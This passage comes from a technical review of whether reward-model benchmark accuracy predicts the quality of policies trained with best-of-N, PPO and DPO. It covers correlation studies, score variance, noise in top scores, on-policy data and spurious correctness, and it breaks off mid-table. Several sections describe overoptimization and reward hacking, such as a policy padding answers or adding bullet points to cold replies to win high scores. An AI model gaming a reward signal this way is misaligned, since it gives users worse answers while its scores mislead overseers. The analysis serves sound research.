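π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained on the copy, and π\* is a policy trained on the true reward with identical settings. Suppose the starting policy averages 2 points of true reward, training on the true reward raises this to 6, and training on a copy raises it to 5. The ratio is 3/4, so training on the copy produced three-quarters of the gain from training on the true reward. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A negative ratio means training on the copy made the policy worse.

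The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to best-of-N being a more local and stable form of optimization. They also took the most accurate copy in each comparison and averaged 1 divided by the rank of its policy, which gave 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. A copy whose policy always ranked second would score 0.5, so choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy usually gave a good policy but often not the best one.

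These correlations come from ten reward models that share a base model and differ only in how many of their training labels the team flipped. Real reward models differ in more ways. In an additional best-of-N experiment, the team tested one set of reward models trained on different amounts of data and another set built on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy predicted policy results much less well across different amounts of training data than across different base models.

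The optimization was also unusually aggressive. The best-of-N runs chose among 1,280 responses, far more than anyone would generate in practice, and the main PPO runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. With a penalty of 0.05, the Spearman correlation for PPO was 0.67, compared with 0.48 without one. The 0.48 should match the 0.61 from the main experiment, which used the same reward models and also had no penalty. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but its size suggests that any of these correlations could be off by 0.1 or more.

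### Which pairs predict best

In the same experiments, accuracy was not clearly more informative when the benchmark's responses came from the policy that developers would train, although some builders believe a benchmark should contain such responses. Wen and colleagues built versions of the benchmark that each used responses from a single model. For PPO, responses from the policy's own starting model gave the highest correlation, 0.65, but the original RewardBench responses gave 0.61, and the uncertainty was about 0.05. For best-of-N, the policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation, 0.64.

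The quality of the responses made more difference. The team ranked many responses to each prompt by true reward, then drew the chosen and rejected ones from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy was the best predictor of best-of-N results when the chosen responses were average and the rejected ones poor. For PPO, it was most predictive when the chosen responses were very good and the rejected ones average. PPO changes the policy more, so more of the comparisons during training are between good responses. A benchmark intended for PPO should therefore include many pairs in which even the rejected response is decent.

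Benchmark accuracy predicts policy results less well when the benchmark's prompts differ from the policy's tasks, but the relationship is not simple. For each RewardBench category, the table shows how well accuracy in that category predicted policy results in the same category, and which other category's accuracy predicted them best.

| Policy results in | Best-of-N: same category | Best-of-N: best other category | PPO: same category | PPO: best other category |
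|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.68 (Chat Hard) | 0.35 | 0.61 (Safety) |
| Chat Hard | 0.68 | 0.66 (Safety) | 0.48 | 0.58 (Safety) |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.65 (Safety) | 0.53 | 0.46 (Safety) |
| Math | 0.61 | 0.34 (Chat Hard) | 0.15 | 0.31 (Safety) |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.71 (Chat Hard) | 0.53 | 0.52 (Chat Hard) |

For best-of-N, accuracy on math pairs is by far the best predictor of math results, and accuracy on code pairs best predicts code results. Chat pairs predict even chat results poorly, perhaps because most of the pairs are too easy. PPO trains on all the prompts at once, so what the policy learns from one category can change its answers in another, and the advantage of matching categories largely disappears. As the share of reworded prompts in the benchmark grew, the correlation between accuracy and results changed little for best-of-N but fell steadily for PPO.

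Using more responses per prompt slightly improved prediction. With five responses and all ten possible pairs, accuracy correlated with best-of-N results at 0.66, compared with 0.64 for a single pair. For PPO, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64. When the total number of responses was fixed, using more responses per prompt generally improved prediction more than using more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the benchmark grew.

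The advantage of extra responses also depends on the labeling budget. The team simulated noisy annotators who could make only a fixed number of comparisons. Extra responses still helped for best-of-N, though with diminishing returns when the budget was small, and made no clear difference for PPO. Three to five responses per prompt therefore make sense when a program can check them, but two may be enough when people have to compare them.

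### Human votes on nine trained policies

A simulated true reward can't show whether people will like the trained policy. Frick and colleagues measured this directly to validate PPE. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, mostly from Chatbot Arena, and scored the responses with nine reward models. For each reward model, they built a training set by pairing the response it scored highest with one from a randomly drawn rank. They used the same ranks for every reward model, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on each set with DPO.

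Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine resulting policies and three untrained models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models. The team used the Bradley-Terry model to calculate Arena scores from the votes. The table shows the policies' scores next to each reward model's accuracy on the correctness part of PPE.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score | 95% interval | PPE correctness accuracy |
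|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 69% |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 62% |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 60% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 64% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 61% |
| None (starting policy) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 61% |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56% |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 61% |

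The best policy leads the worst by 44 points, which on the usual scale means it wins about 56% of their comparisons. The four lowest policies are within 4 points of one another, so their order is essentially random. They are also slightly below the starting policy, so training with those reward models brought no visible benefit.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between PPE and these results. They calculated it from rankings, so the arbitrary order of the last four policies counts as much as the real differences among the higher-ranked ones. With only nine reward models, the confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be weak or very strong.

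A single reward model can also account for much of a correlation this size. Based on the rounded figures in the table, the correlation between correctness accuracy and Arena score is about 0.60, but it drops to 0.33 without Athene 70B. Frick and three of his coauthors had also worked on the Athene 70B language model project, which produced that reward model. The blind voting protects the Arena scores, but a replication by another group would still be valuable.

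Searching many metrics for a good one can also make the best results look too strong. PPE compared policy results with five metrics on five correctness tests and seven metrics on seven categories of human votes, 74 combinations in all. If none of these were related to policy quality, each would have about a 0.8% chance of reaching a correlation of 0.77 with nine reward models. If the 74 were also independent, at least one would reach it about 43% of the time. PPE's metrics overlap heavily, so the real risk is lower, and accuracy was a sensible choice before anyone saw the results. But the highest of the 74 correlations will probably be lower in a new experiment.

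That caution applies to the finding that a reward model's weakest categories matter most. Summarizing accuracy by a low quantile of the category scores instead of the average raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80. The idea is plausible, but the improvement is too small to confirm it.

Accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores better than accuracy on checkable answers did, partly because those votes and the votes behind the scores both come from Chatbot Arena. Adjusting the Arena scores for style slightly lowered the correlations for human votes and left those for correctness unchanged. A developer who wants to please chat users has some reason to favor preference labels, but the experiment doesn't show which labels predict accuracy on factual or technical work.

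RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores of these nine policies. The team had picked popular, high-scoring reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, so the nine reward models had similar scores, and small quirks could easily reverse their order. The negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that doing better on RewardBench makes a reward model worse.

### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

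Malik and colleagues had far more data for the best-of-N part of their validation. They used each of 113 reward models to pick from 16 responses on seven tests, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the average test result. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.82 to 0.91, but it would be somewhat wider if it accounted for the many reward models the team trained from the same few base models.

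Among the individual domains, Factuality had the highest correlation with the average result, and Math predicted results on the two math tests and the programming test especially well. Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests measures staying on topic or treating equally good answers alike.

The team deliberately chose a weaker policy to write all the responses: Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early version of Tulu that had not yet gone through preference training. Stronger models had so many correct answers among their 16 attempts that even a poor reward model usually picked one. With those models, results on different tests no longer correlated even with one another. A weaker policy makes differences between reward models visible, but it also makes the 0.87 a favorable case. A developer with a strong policy and easy prompts may benefit hardly at all from a better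 reward model.

### Seventeen PPO runs

For the second part, Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu 3 8B SFT policy with PPO, once with each of 17 reward models, and measured each resulting policy's average score on nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and the published DPO-trained version of Tulu scored 60.3.

| Group of reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy score after PPO |
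|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, matching prompts, decent to good | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, a gap of almost 19 points between reward models' benchmark scores made no visible difference to the trained policy. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score in that group trained a policy that scored 60.2, slightly above the 59.8 of the policy trained with the highest-scoring one. The benchmark did identify the bad reward models, one of which severely damaged the policy.

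More surprisingly, the Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. The highest-scoring one raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the mismatch is only in their later training. The gap persisted when the team reduced the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

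The two reward models trained only on Skywork data started from the same model as the policy, but their training prompts differed from those in the PPO runs. These two models did better than the Llama-based ones but worse than the first group. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their policy's family, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

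Only five of the 17 runs involve a mismatch, and all five use the same policy. Training a Llama policy with a Tulu-based reward model would show whether the mismatch causes the problem or whether these Llama-based reward models simply work badly with PPO. The PPE results offer weak support for a family effect. The five reward models built on Llama produced policies with an average Arena score of 1198, compared with 1180 or 1181 for the other four, but those groups also differ in size and training data.

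The experiment's design may partly explain the plateau. PPO reached about the same score as DPO regardless of the reward model, so the policy or the nine tests may have left little room for improvement. The team also reported the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model. A policy that improved and then deteriorated would therefore look as good as one that kept its gains, which hides some of the overoptimization that a better reward model should prevent.

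The published results for all 17 runs make it possible to check how much the correlations depend on the choice of reward models:

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the three bad ones | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Only the first group | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

Including three reward models that nobody would use in practice changes the correlation between benchmark accuracy and PPO performance from strongly negative to strongly positive. The correlation of −0.72 mostly reflects the family effect, because the mismatched reward models score high on the benchmark but train poor policies. The correlation of −0.26 is consistent with no relationship.

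The pattern is not specific to RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues also list scores on the other benchmarks, which give these correlations for the 14 usable reward models:

| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |

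PPE's correctness part shares two test sources with the best-of-16 results, which helps its score. Its human votes don't have that advantage and still predict best. With 14 reward models, the intervals for 0.88 and 0.65 overlap, so the results don't establish that either benchmark is better. They do show that a high correlation across 113 reward models doesn't guarantee the best prediction among the good ones.

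### Studies from late 2025 and 2026

Ma and colleagues tested whether Personalized RewardBench predicts how well a policy serves individual users. They used six reward models with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger language model judged the responses by each user's rubric. The Spearman correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two older sets of personalized preferences had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

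With only six reward models, a random ranking would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Personalized RewardBench also scores 0.92 and 0.93 on NDCG, a measure that gives most of its weight to the top of a ranking. Random rankings of six models average about 0.70 on NDCG, so these scores are less impressive than they look. They are high mainly because the benchmark's top reward model, InternLM2 7B, also trained the best policy.

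Nearly all of the disagreement comes from InternLM2 1.8B. This reward model is right on only about 54% of the benchmark's pairs, but its policy came second under both methods. Without it, the Spearman correlation for PPO would be 0.90. Benchmark accuracy may predict the policy well with one exception, or the benchmark may not measure something that makes a low-scoring reward model useful. Six reward models are too few to tell which. The paper's confidence intervals don't help, because they account for the choice of test pairs but not the choice of reward models.

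The test conditions also favored the benchmark. The policies answered the benchmark's own questions, and the judge used the same rubrics that had been used to pick the chosen responses. PPO ran without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and two of the six policies ended up clearly worse than it on average.

In this study, the policy trained with InternLM2 20B was the worst and the one trained with InternLM2 7B was the best. The two reward models were also far apart in the PPE experiment, where the policy trained with the 7B model scored 1204 and the one trained with the 20B model scored 1173. The 7B model's advantage is probably real, because it appeared in both experiments even though they used different policies, algorithms and judges. However, the 7B model scores lower on the correctness part of PPE, with 60% against 63% for the 20B model.

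In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found that ranking accuracy often correlates poorly with performance after RLHF in tests with policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They then developed versions of accuracy that give more weight to errors likely to harm training. For example, a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never produces should make little difference. The weighted versions usually predicted performance better than plain accuracy, but the correlation could still be weak. The weights depend on the starting policy, so a benchmark that uses them can't give a reward model one score that holds for every developer.

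For generative reward models, the correlation between accuracy and RLHF results is similarly weak, ranging from 0.22 to 0.38 on the three benchmarks in *R-Align* (2026).

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on language models trained at Nvidia, describes the same problem. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of different sizes and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. RewardBench scores tracked reward-model quality overall, but a reward model with a higher score didn't necessarily produce a policy that did better on ArenaHard. Training with the 7B reward model tended to make the policy's answers longer. Training with the 72B one kept lengths much more stable and gave the best results after adjusting for style. It also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition. On programming tests, the choice of reward model changed the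 results by less than 1%.

Many papers offer more limited evidence, showing that a new reward model beats an older one on a benchmark and also trains a better policy. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) reports two such results, using DPO for training and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval for evaluation.

| Starting model | Gain on RM-Bench | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Gain in policy win rate |
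|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 0.7 points | 5.1 points | 6.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.5 points | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |

Benchmark accuracy and the policy both improved in each comparison, but the much larger accuracy gain, on RM-Bench, came with the smaller policy improvement. Two comparisons are too few to estimate a correlation, and papers that introduce a new method are more likely to be published when both results improve.

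### Why the correlations differ

The table lists the main results together.

| Benchmark | Reward models | Method | Measure of policy quality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, relabeled by a true reward | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | True reward | 0.75 |
| RewardBench, relabeled by a true reward | 10 | PPO | True reward | 0.61 |
| PPE | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| RewardBench | 9 | DPO | Human votes | Negative |
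| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven tests | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 | 17 | PPO | Nine tests | 0.72 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | Best-of-16 | Rubric-based judge | 0.26 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | PPO | Rubric-based judge | 0.37 |

The algorithm explains part of the spread. In best-of-N sampling, a reward model does almost the same task as in a benchmark, ranking finished responses to a prompt. In PPO, the policy changes in response to the scores and begins to write responses that nobody anticipated when choosing the test pairs. The results also depend on the drift penalty, the prompts and the match between reward model and policy. DPO as Frick and colleagues used it lies between best-of-N sampling and PPO, because the reward model ranks a fixed set of responses and the policy then trains on the result.

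The range of reward models matters at least as much. Suppose that benchmark score and policy quality have a correlation of *r* across a wide group, and that someone repeats the study with a narrower group whose benchmark scores have only a fraction *u* of the original standard deviation. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the new correlation will be

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

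With *r* = 0.87 and *u* = 1/4, the result is 0.40. A benchmark could therefore show a correlation of 0.87 in a study that includes very weak reward models and 0.40 in one limited to the top of the leaderboard, even though it predicts equally well in both. Developers usually choose among good reward models, so the lower figure is more relevant to them. A narrow range can't by itself produce a truly negative relationship, but when the true relationship is weakly positive and the study has only nine reward models, a negative result by chance is unsurprising.

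The measures of policy quality differ too. Arena users reward style as well as correctness, answer keys test only correctness, and a simulated true reward may miss the same flaws as the reward models trained to imitate it. A benchmark can therefore predict one measure well and another badly. Reward models may also differ in ways that none of these measures detects. For example, a policy trained with one reward model may learn to pad its answers but still get the final answer right.

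Benchmarks reliably identify very bad reward models and predict best-of-N results reasonably well. The evidence doesn't support using benchmark scores to choose between two decent reward models for PPO, especially if they come from different model families.

### What to run before claiming predictive value

A builder should start with best-of-N sampling, because the responses are generated once and every reward model can score the same set. Ideally, the test should include at least 20 reward models. If the observed correlation is 0.77, about 21 are enough to put the lower end of its confidence interval above 0.5. The policy should sometimes get each test prompt right and sometimes get it wrong, because otherwise the choice of reward model can't affect the result. The test prompts must not appear in the benchmark.

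Best-of-N results don't justify a claim about RLHF, so the builder also needs training runs with the algorithm that developers will use. A good plan would do the following:

- Choose most of the reward models from the range that developers would seriously consider, and report separately any bad ones added as a check.
- Include reward models from the policy's own family and from others, and train at least two different policies so that each family is sometimes the matching one.
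- Repeat several runs with a new random seed. The nine best PPO results for RewardBench 2 lie within 1.2 points, and without repeats nobody can tell whether those differences mean anything.
- Record the policy's quality throughout training and report the final checkpoint as well as the best one.
- Fix the benchmark metric before looking at the policy results, or choose it on one group of reward models and test it on another.

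The report should show every reward model's benchmark score and policy result, and give the correlation between them with an interval based on the number of reward models. It should also give the correlation without the weakest reward models and within each family. Comparing the benchmark with a simple predictor, such as the size of the reward model, would show whether the benchmark adds anything.

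Builders who can't afford many runs may soon have a cheaper way to screen reward models. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, predict the policy that training on a new reward would produce by combining policies already trained on other rewards. For each existing policy π_k, they calculate φ_k = log(π_k/π_ref), the amount by which training changed the log-probability of a response compared with the starting policy π_ref. They then score a small set of responses with the new reward model and find the weights α_k for which the weighted sum of these changes best matches the scores. Adding the weighted changes to the starting policy's log-probabilities, one token at a time, gives an approximate policy that can write responses without any new training:

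$$\log \pi_{\text{new}} = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \sum_k \alpha_k \phi_k + \text{constant}$$

Checking the fit on held-out responses shows how much of the new reward the existing policies can account for. If they account for too little, the builder still has to run the training. When the new reward was a combination of the old ones, the method recovered most of the gain from real training, often with errors no larger than the difference between two training runs. Hamidieh and colleagues worked mainly with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and didn't use the method to validate a benchmark. The method would probably miss a reward model that leads the policy into a failure that none of the existing policies shows.

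A developer who only needs to pick a reward model can do much less. They can use a benchmark to discard the weak candidates, retrain the best two or three recipes on a model from their policy's family, and run a short PPO trial with each.

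## Why equally accurate reward models can train different policies

Two reward models can rank the same share of benchmark pairs correctly and still train very different policies. One may give all the policy's responses nearly the same score, or score a few bad responses highest. It may fail on responses that the policy produces only late in training, or pick the right response because of its formatting. Researchers have mostly studied these problems one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the weak correlations in the previous section.

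### Scores that are too close together

Policy gradient methods such as PPO make a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below. If all the responses to a prompt score about the same, the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

Suppose that a policy writes three responses to a prompt equally often. Model A scores them 1, 0.99 and 0.98, while model B scores them 1, 0 and −1. Both models rank the responses in the same order, so they have the same accuracy. The variance of the scores is about 0.000067 for A and 0.67 for B, a 10,000-fold difference. This variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses, *y* and *y′*, drawn independently from the policy:

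$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, and variance only on its size.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low variance makes RLHF slow, however accurate the reward model is. Let *T* be the training time needed to raise the policy's average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount, and let π₀ be the starting policy. Then

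$$T \;\ge\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The average runs over the training prompts. The constant *c* depends on the size of the improvement, the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the maximum response length and the network. The bound holds whether "reward" means the reward model's own score or the true quality of the responses. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact gradients. It shows that low variance makes the gradient small at the start and prevents it from growing quickly later.

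In the example, the bound is about 22 times higher for A than for B, because the cube root of 10,000 is 21.5. With no drift penalty and the same learning rate, training with A actually takes 100 times as long, because A's gradient is 100 times smaller than B's.

Multiplying A's scores by 100 would fix this example, but real reward models are harder to fix. Most of a reward model's range may go to separating sensible answers from gibberish, leaving only tiny gaps between the answers the policy writes. Training also estimates the gradient from a limited sample of responses, and larger scores amplify the noise in that estimate. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change the pattern of their results.

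They also proved that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and a very inaccurate one that trains it quickly. The inaccurate one gives a high score to one good response that the policy sometimes writes and much lower scores to everything else. With 1,000 possible responses, it ranks at most 0.2% of the pairs correctly. The proof uses a simplified policy that learns a separate value for each response. It shows only that accuracy doesn't determine the speed of training, not that accurate reward models are bad for training.

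Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, which may be one reason benchmarks predict best-of-N results better than PPO results.

### Testing the effect of variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the true reward and trained five reward models on pairs it labeled. Some pairs contained on-policy responses, sampled from the policy the team was about to train, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The others came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with responses from other models. The team made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring the variance.

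| Reward model | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
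| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with the smaller gaps never misranked a pair, but it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and sometimes reversed. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given level of true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

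After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback's. The average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94.

These correlations come from only six reward models, since they leave out the true reward. The artificial model with the smaller gaps lowers the correlations for accuracy, because it combines perfect accuracy with slow training. Among the five ordinary models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses fall together, so those five can't show which of the two matters more. They do show that a benchmark of other models' responses can be misleading, since the reward model with no on-policy training data had the highest UltraFeedback accuracy of the five but the lowest accuracy and variance on the policy's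 own responses.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

The variance in reward depends on which responses the policy writes, so the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another slowly. Razin and colleagues prove this using two reward models that each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first response learns quickly from the first reward model. It learns almost nothing from the second, because all of its usual responses get the same score. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes the second response.

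The team then trained several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that raised the true reward most varied by policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest variance for every policy. The reward it assigned also rose the most during training, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model was too inaccurate. High variance is therefore useful only in a reasonably accurate reward model. A mismatch between reward model and policy could also partly explain why Llama-based reward models trained a Tulu policy poorly in RewardBench 2.

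An error in a reward model can help one policy and hurt another. Shang and colleagues analyze which responses gain probability during training. In the simplest version of their model, the push toward a response is its probability times how far its score is above the policy's average. The table applies this formula to an invented policy that writes mostly poor answers.

| | Poor answer | Mediocre answer | Excellent answer |
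|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| True score | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Push with the true scores | −0.110 | +0.102 | +0.008 |
| Push if the mediocre answer scores 0 | −0.007 | −0.003 | +0.010 |

With the true scores, the push toward the mediocre answer is 12 times stronger than the push toward the excellent one, so the policy first learns to write mediocre answers. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck in this state for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a 0 prevents this, although it would lose a point on any benchmark pair that compares a mediocre answer with a poor one. The same error would hurt a policy that never writes excellent answers, because mediocre answers are the best it can learn.

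Developers can measure the variance by sampling several responses to each training prompt from their policy and scoring them with each candidate reward model. They don't need labels for this, but they need to put the scores on a common scale first.

### Noise in the highest scores

Selecting responses by score also selects errors that raise the score. Wen and colleagues describe the simplest case in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They assume that a reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions, with variances σ_r² for the true reward and σ² for the noise. If training or selection raises the average score by some amount, the share of that gain that is real is

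$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}$$

Wen and colleagues express the accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically. Their assumptions also lead to a simple formula, which the paper doesn't give. The correlation between the score and the true reward is √*d*, and two normal variables with that correlation order a random pair the same way with probability

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}$$

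At 60% accuracy, about 10% of the apparent gain is real. At 75%, half is real, and at 90%, about 90% is real.

For example, suppose the true reward and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, which gives an accuracy of 75%. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then scores about 2.5 points above average, but its true reward is only 1.25 points above average. A perfect reward model would pick a response with a true reward 1.77 points above average.

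In this model, equally accurate reward models lose the same share of the apparent gain, and the true reward never falls as selection gets stronger. Wen and colleagues' data differ on both points. Some pairs of reward models fell well off the predicted curve. Stronger best-of-N selection caused almost no decline in the true reward when that reward was the model they trained without flipped labels. When it was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, the true reward declined noticeably for nearly all the imperfect copies, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. The errors must therefore have had some structure that independent normal noise lacks.

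A reward model can give very high scores to a small group of bad responses. Suppose it ranks all responses correctly except for a bad 1%, which it puts at the top. It would be right on about 98% of random pairs, and the formula would predict that 99.6% of the apparent gain is real. But a sample of 100 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one of the bad ones, and best-of-100 sampling would then pick it.

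A benchmark can detect when a reward model overrates bad responses if the benchmark has many verified responses per prompt, as PPE does for its best-of-K curves. Rarer errors are harder to find. If only one response in 10,000 is bad and overrated, only about 0.3% of PPE's sets of 32 responses would contain one. PPO can still make such a response common, because each time the policy writes it, the high score makes it more likely.

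A reward model that does well in best-of-N sampling can therefore still make a policy worse during PPO. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares a standard Bradley-Terry reward model with two variants. All three performed similarly in best-of-N sampling, but the policies trained with the two variants quickly got worse during PPO. The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter policy and a larger reward model as a proxy for true quality.

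### Responses that change during training

As the policy improves, its responses differ more and more from those in the benchmark and the reward model's training data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound on the resulting error. The bound depends on how well the reward model fits its training data and how well those data cover the trained policy's responses. Collecting preference data closer to the policy's responses can reduce the mismatch, but the theory doesn't determine how many labels to collect.

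In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested whether on-policy data help. They trained three versions of a generative reward model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether solutions to hard math problems were correct. They trained each version in the same way, but on solutions from a different model, and then used each to train the same Qwen3-1.7B policy. The table shows the policy's average score on five math competitions.

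| Reward model used for training | Source of its training solutions | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-32B without extra training | – | 41.9 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.1 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | 40.4 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-1.7B, the policy itself | 43.4 |

All three trained versions became more accurate on held-out solutions from the same source as their own training data, but only the on-policy version trained a better policy than the untrained judge did. A benchmark of Llama's solutions would have shown an improvement that didn't help train this policy.

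The evidence for on-policy training is weaker than it looks from the averages. Almost all of the 1.5-point advantage over the untrained judge comes from one competition, where the policy scored 33.3% instead of 26.7%, a difference of two problems in 30. On the other four competitions, the advantage is 0.3 points. The lead over the two off-policy versions depends less on that one competition and is about 1.3 points on the other four.

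The team also trained the policy with the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model from the audit described earlier, which was the highest-scoring public reward model on RewardBench 2 at the time. The policy averaged 36.0, barely above its starting score. It reached 38.8 when the judge was instead a copy of the policy's own starting model.

A reward model can also keep learning while the policy trains. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) update a reward model on the policy's latest responses without new labels. They add a component that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to each prompt. Training then raises scores above this average, lowers scores below it, and skips responses whose scores are close to it, especially early on.

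With a Qwen3-4B policy, this raised the reward model's average on six benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3, compared with 76.4 after further training on fixed preference data. With the policy frozen, the average reached only 76.5, so responses from the improving policy seem to have been more useful. A new policy trained with the updated reward model also did better than one trained with the original. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.2%, compared with 51.7%, and its win rate on a set of difficult requests was 33.9%, compared with 30.2%.

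However, the team didn't train a policy with the reward model that was further trained on fixed data, so the better policy may not be due to the on-policy responses. The reward model also learns from its own scores, so if it confidently overrates a bad response, the update will make the error worse. The experiments used only small models and automatic judges.

Testing on responses from the starting policy covers only the beginning of training, and it didn't clearly help in Wen and colleagues' experiments. A more complete test would measure the reward model's accuracy at several points during training, using labeled responses saved at each point. A drop in accuracy while its scores keep rising would be an early sign of overoptimization.

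### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A reward model can also choose the right response because of a feature that merely accompanies quality. *R-Align* gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and offers advice as a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. A generative reward model correctly chooses the first, but its explanation mentions only the list. During RLHF, a policy could then get a high score by adding bullet points to unsympathetic answers.

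The paper compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. It measures spurious correctness, which is the share of correct verdicts that have unsound reasons. The RewardBench 2 figures come from splitting each item into pairs and leaving out the Ties subset.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
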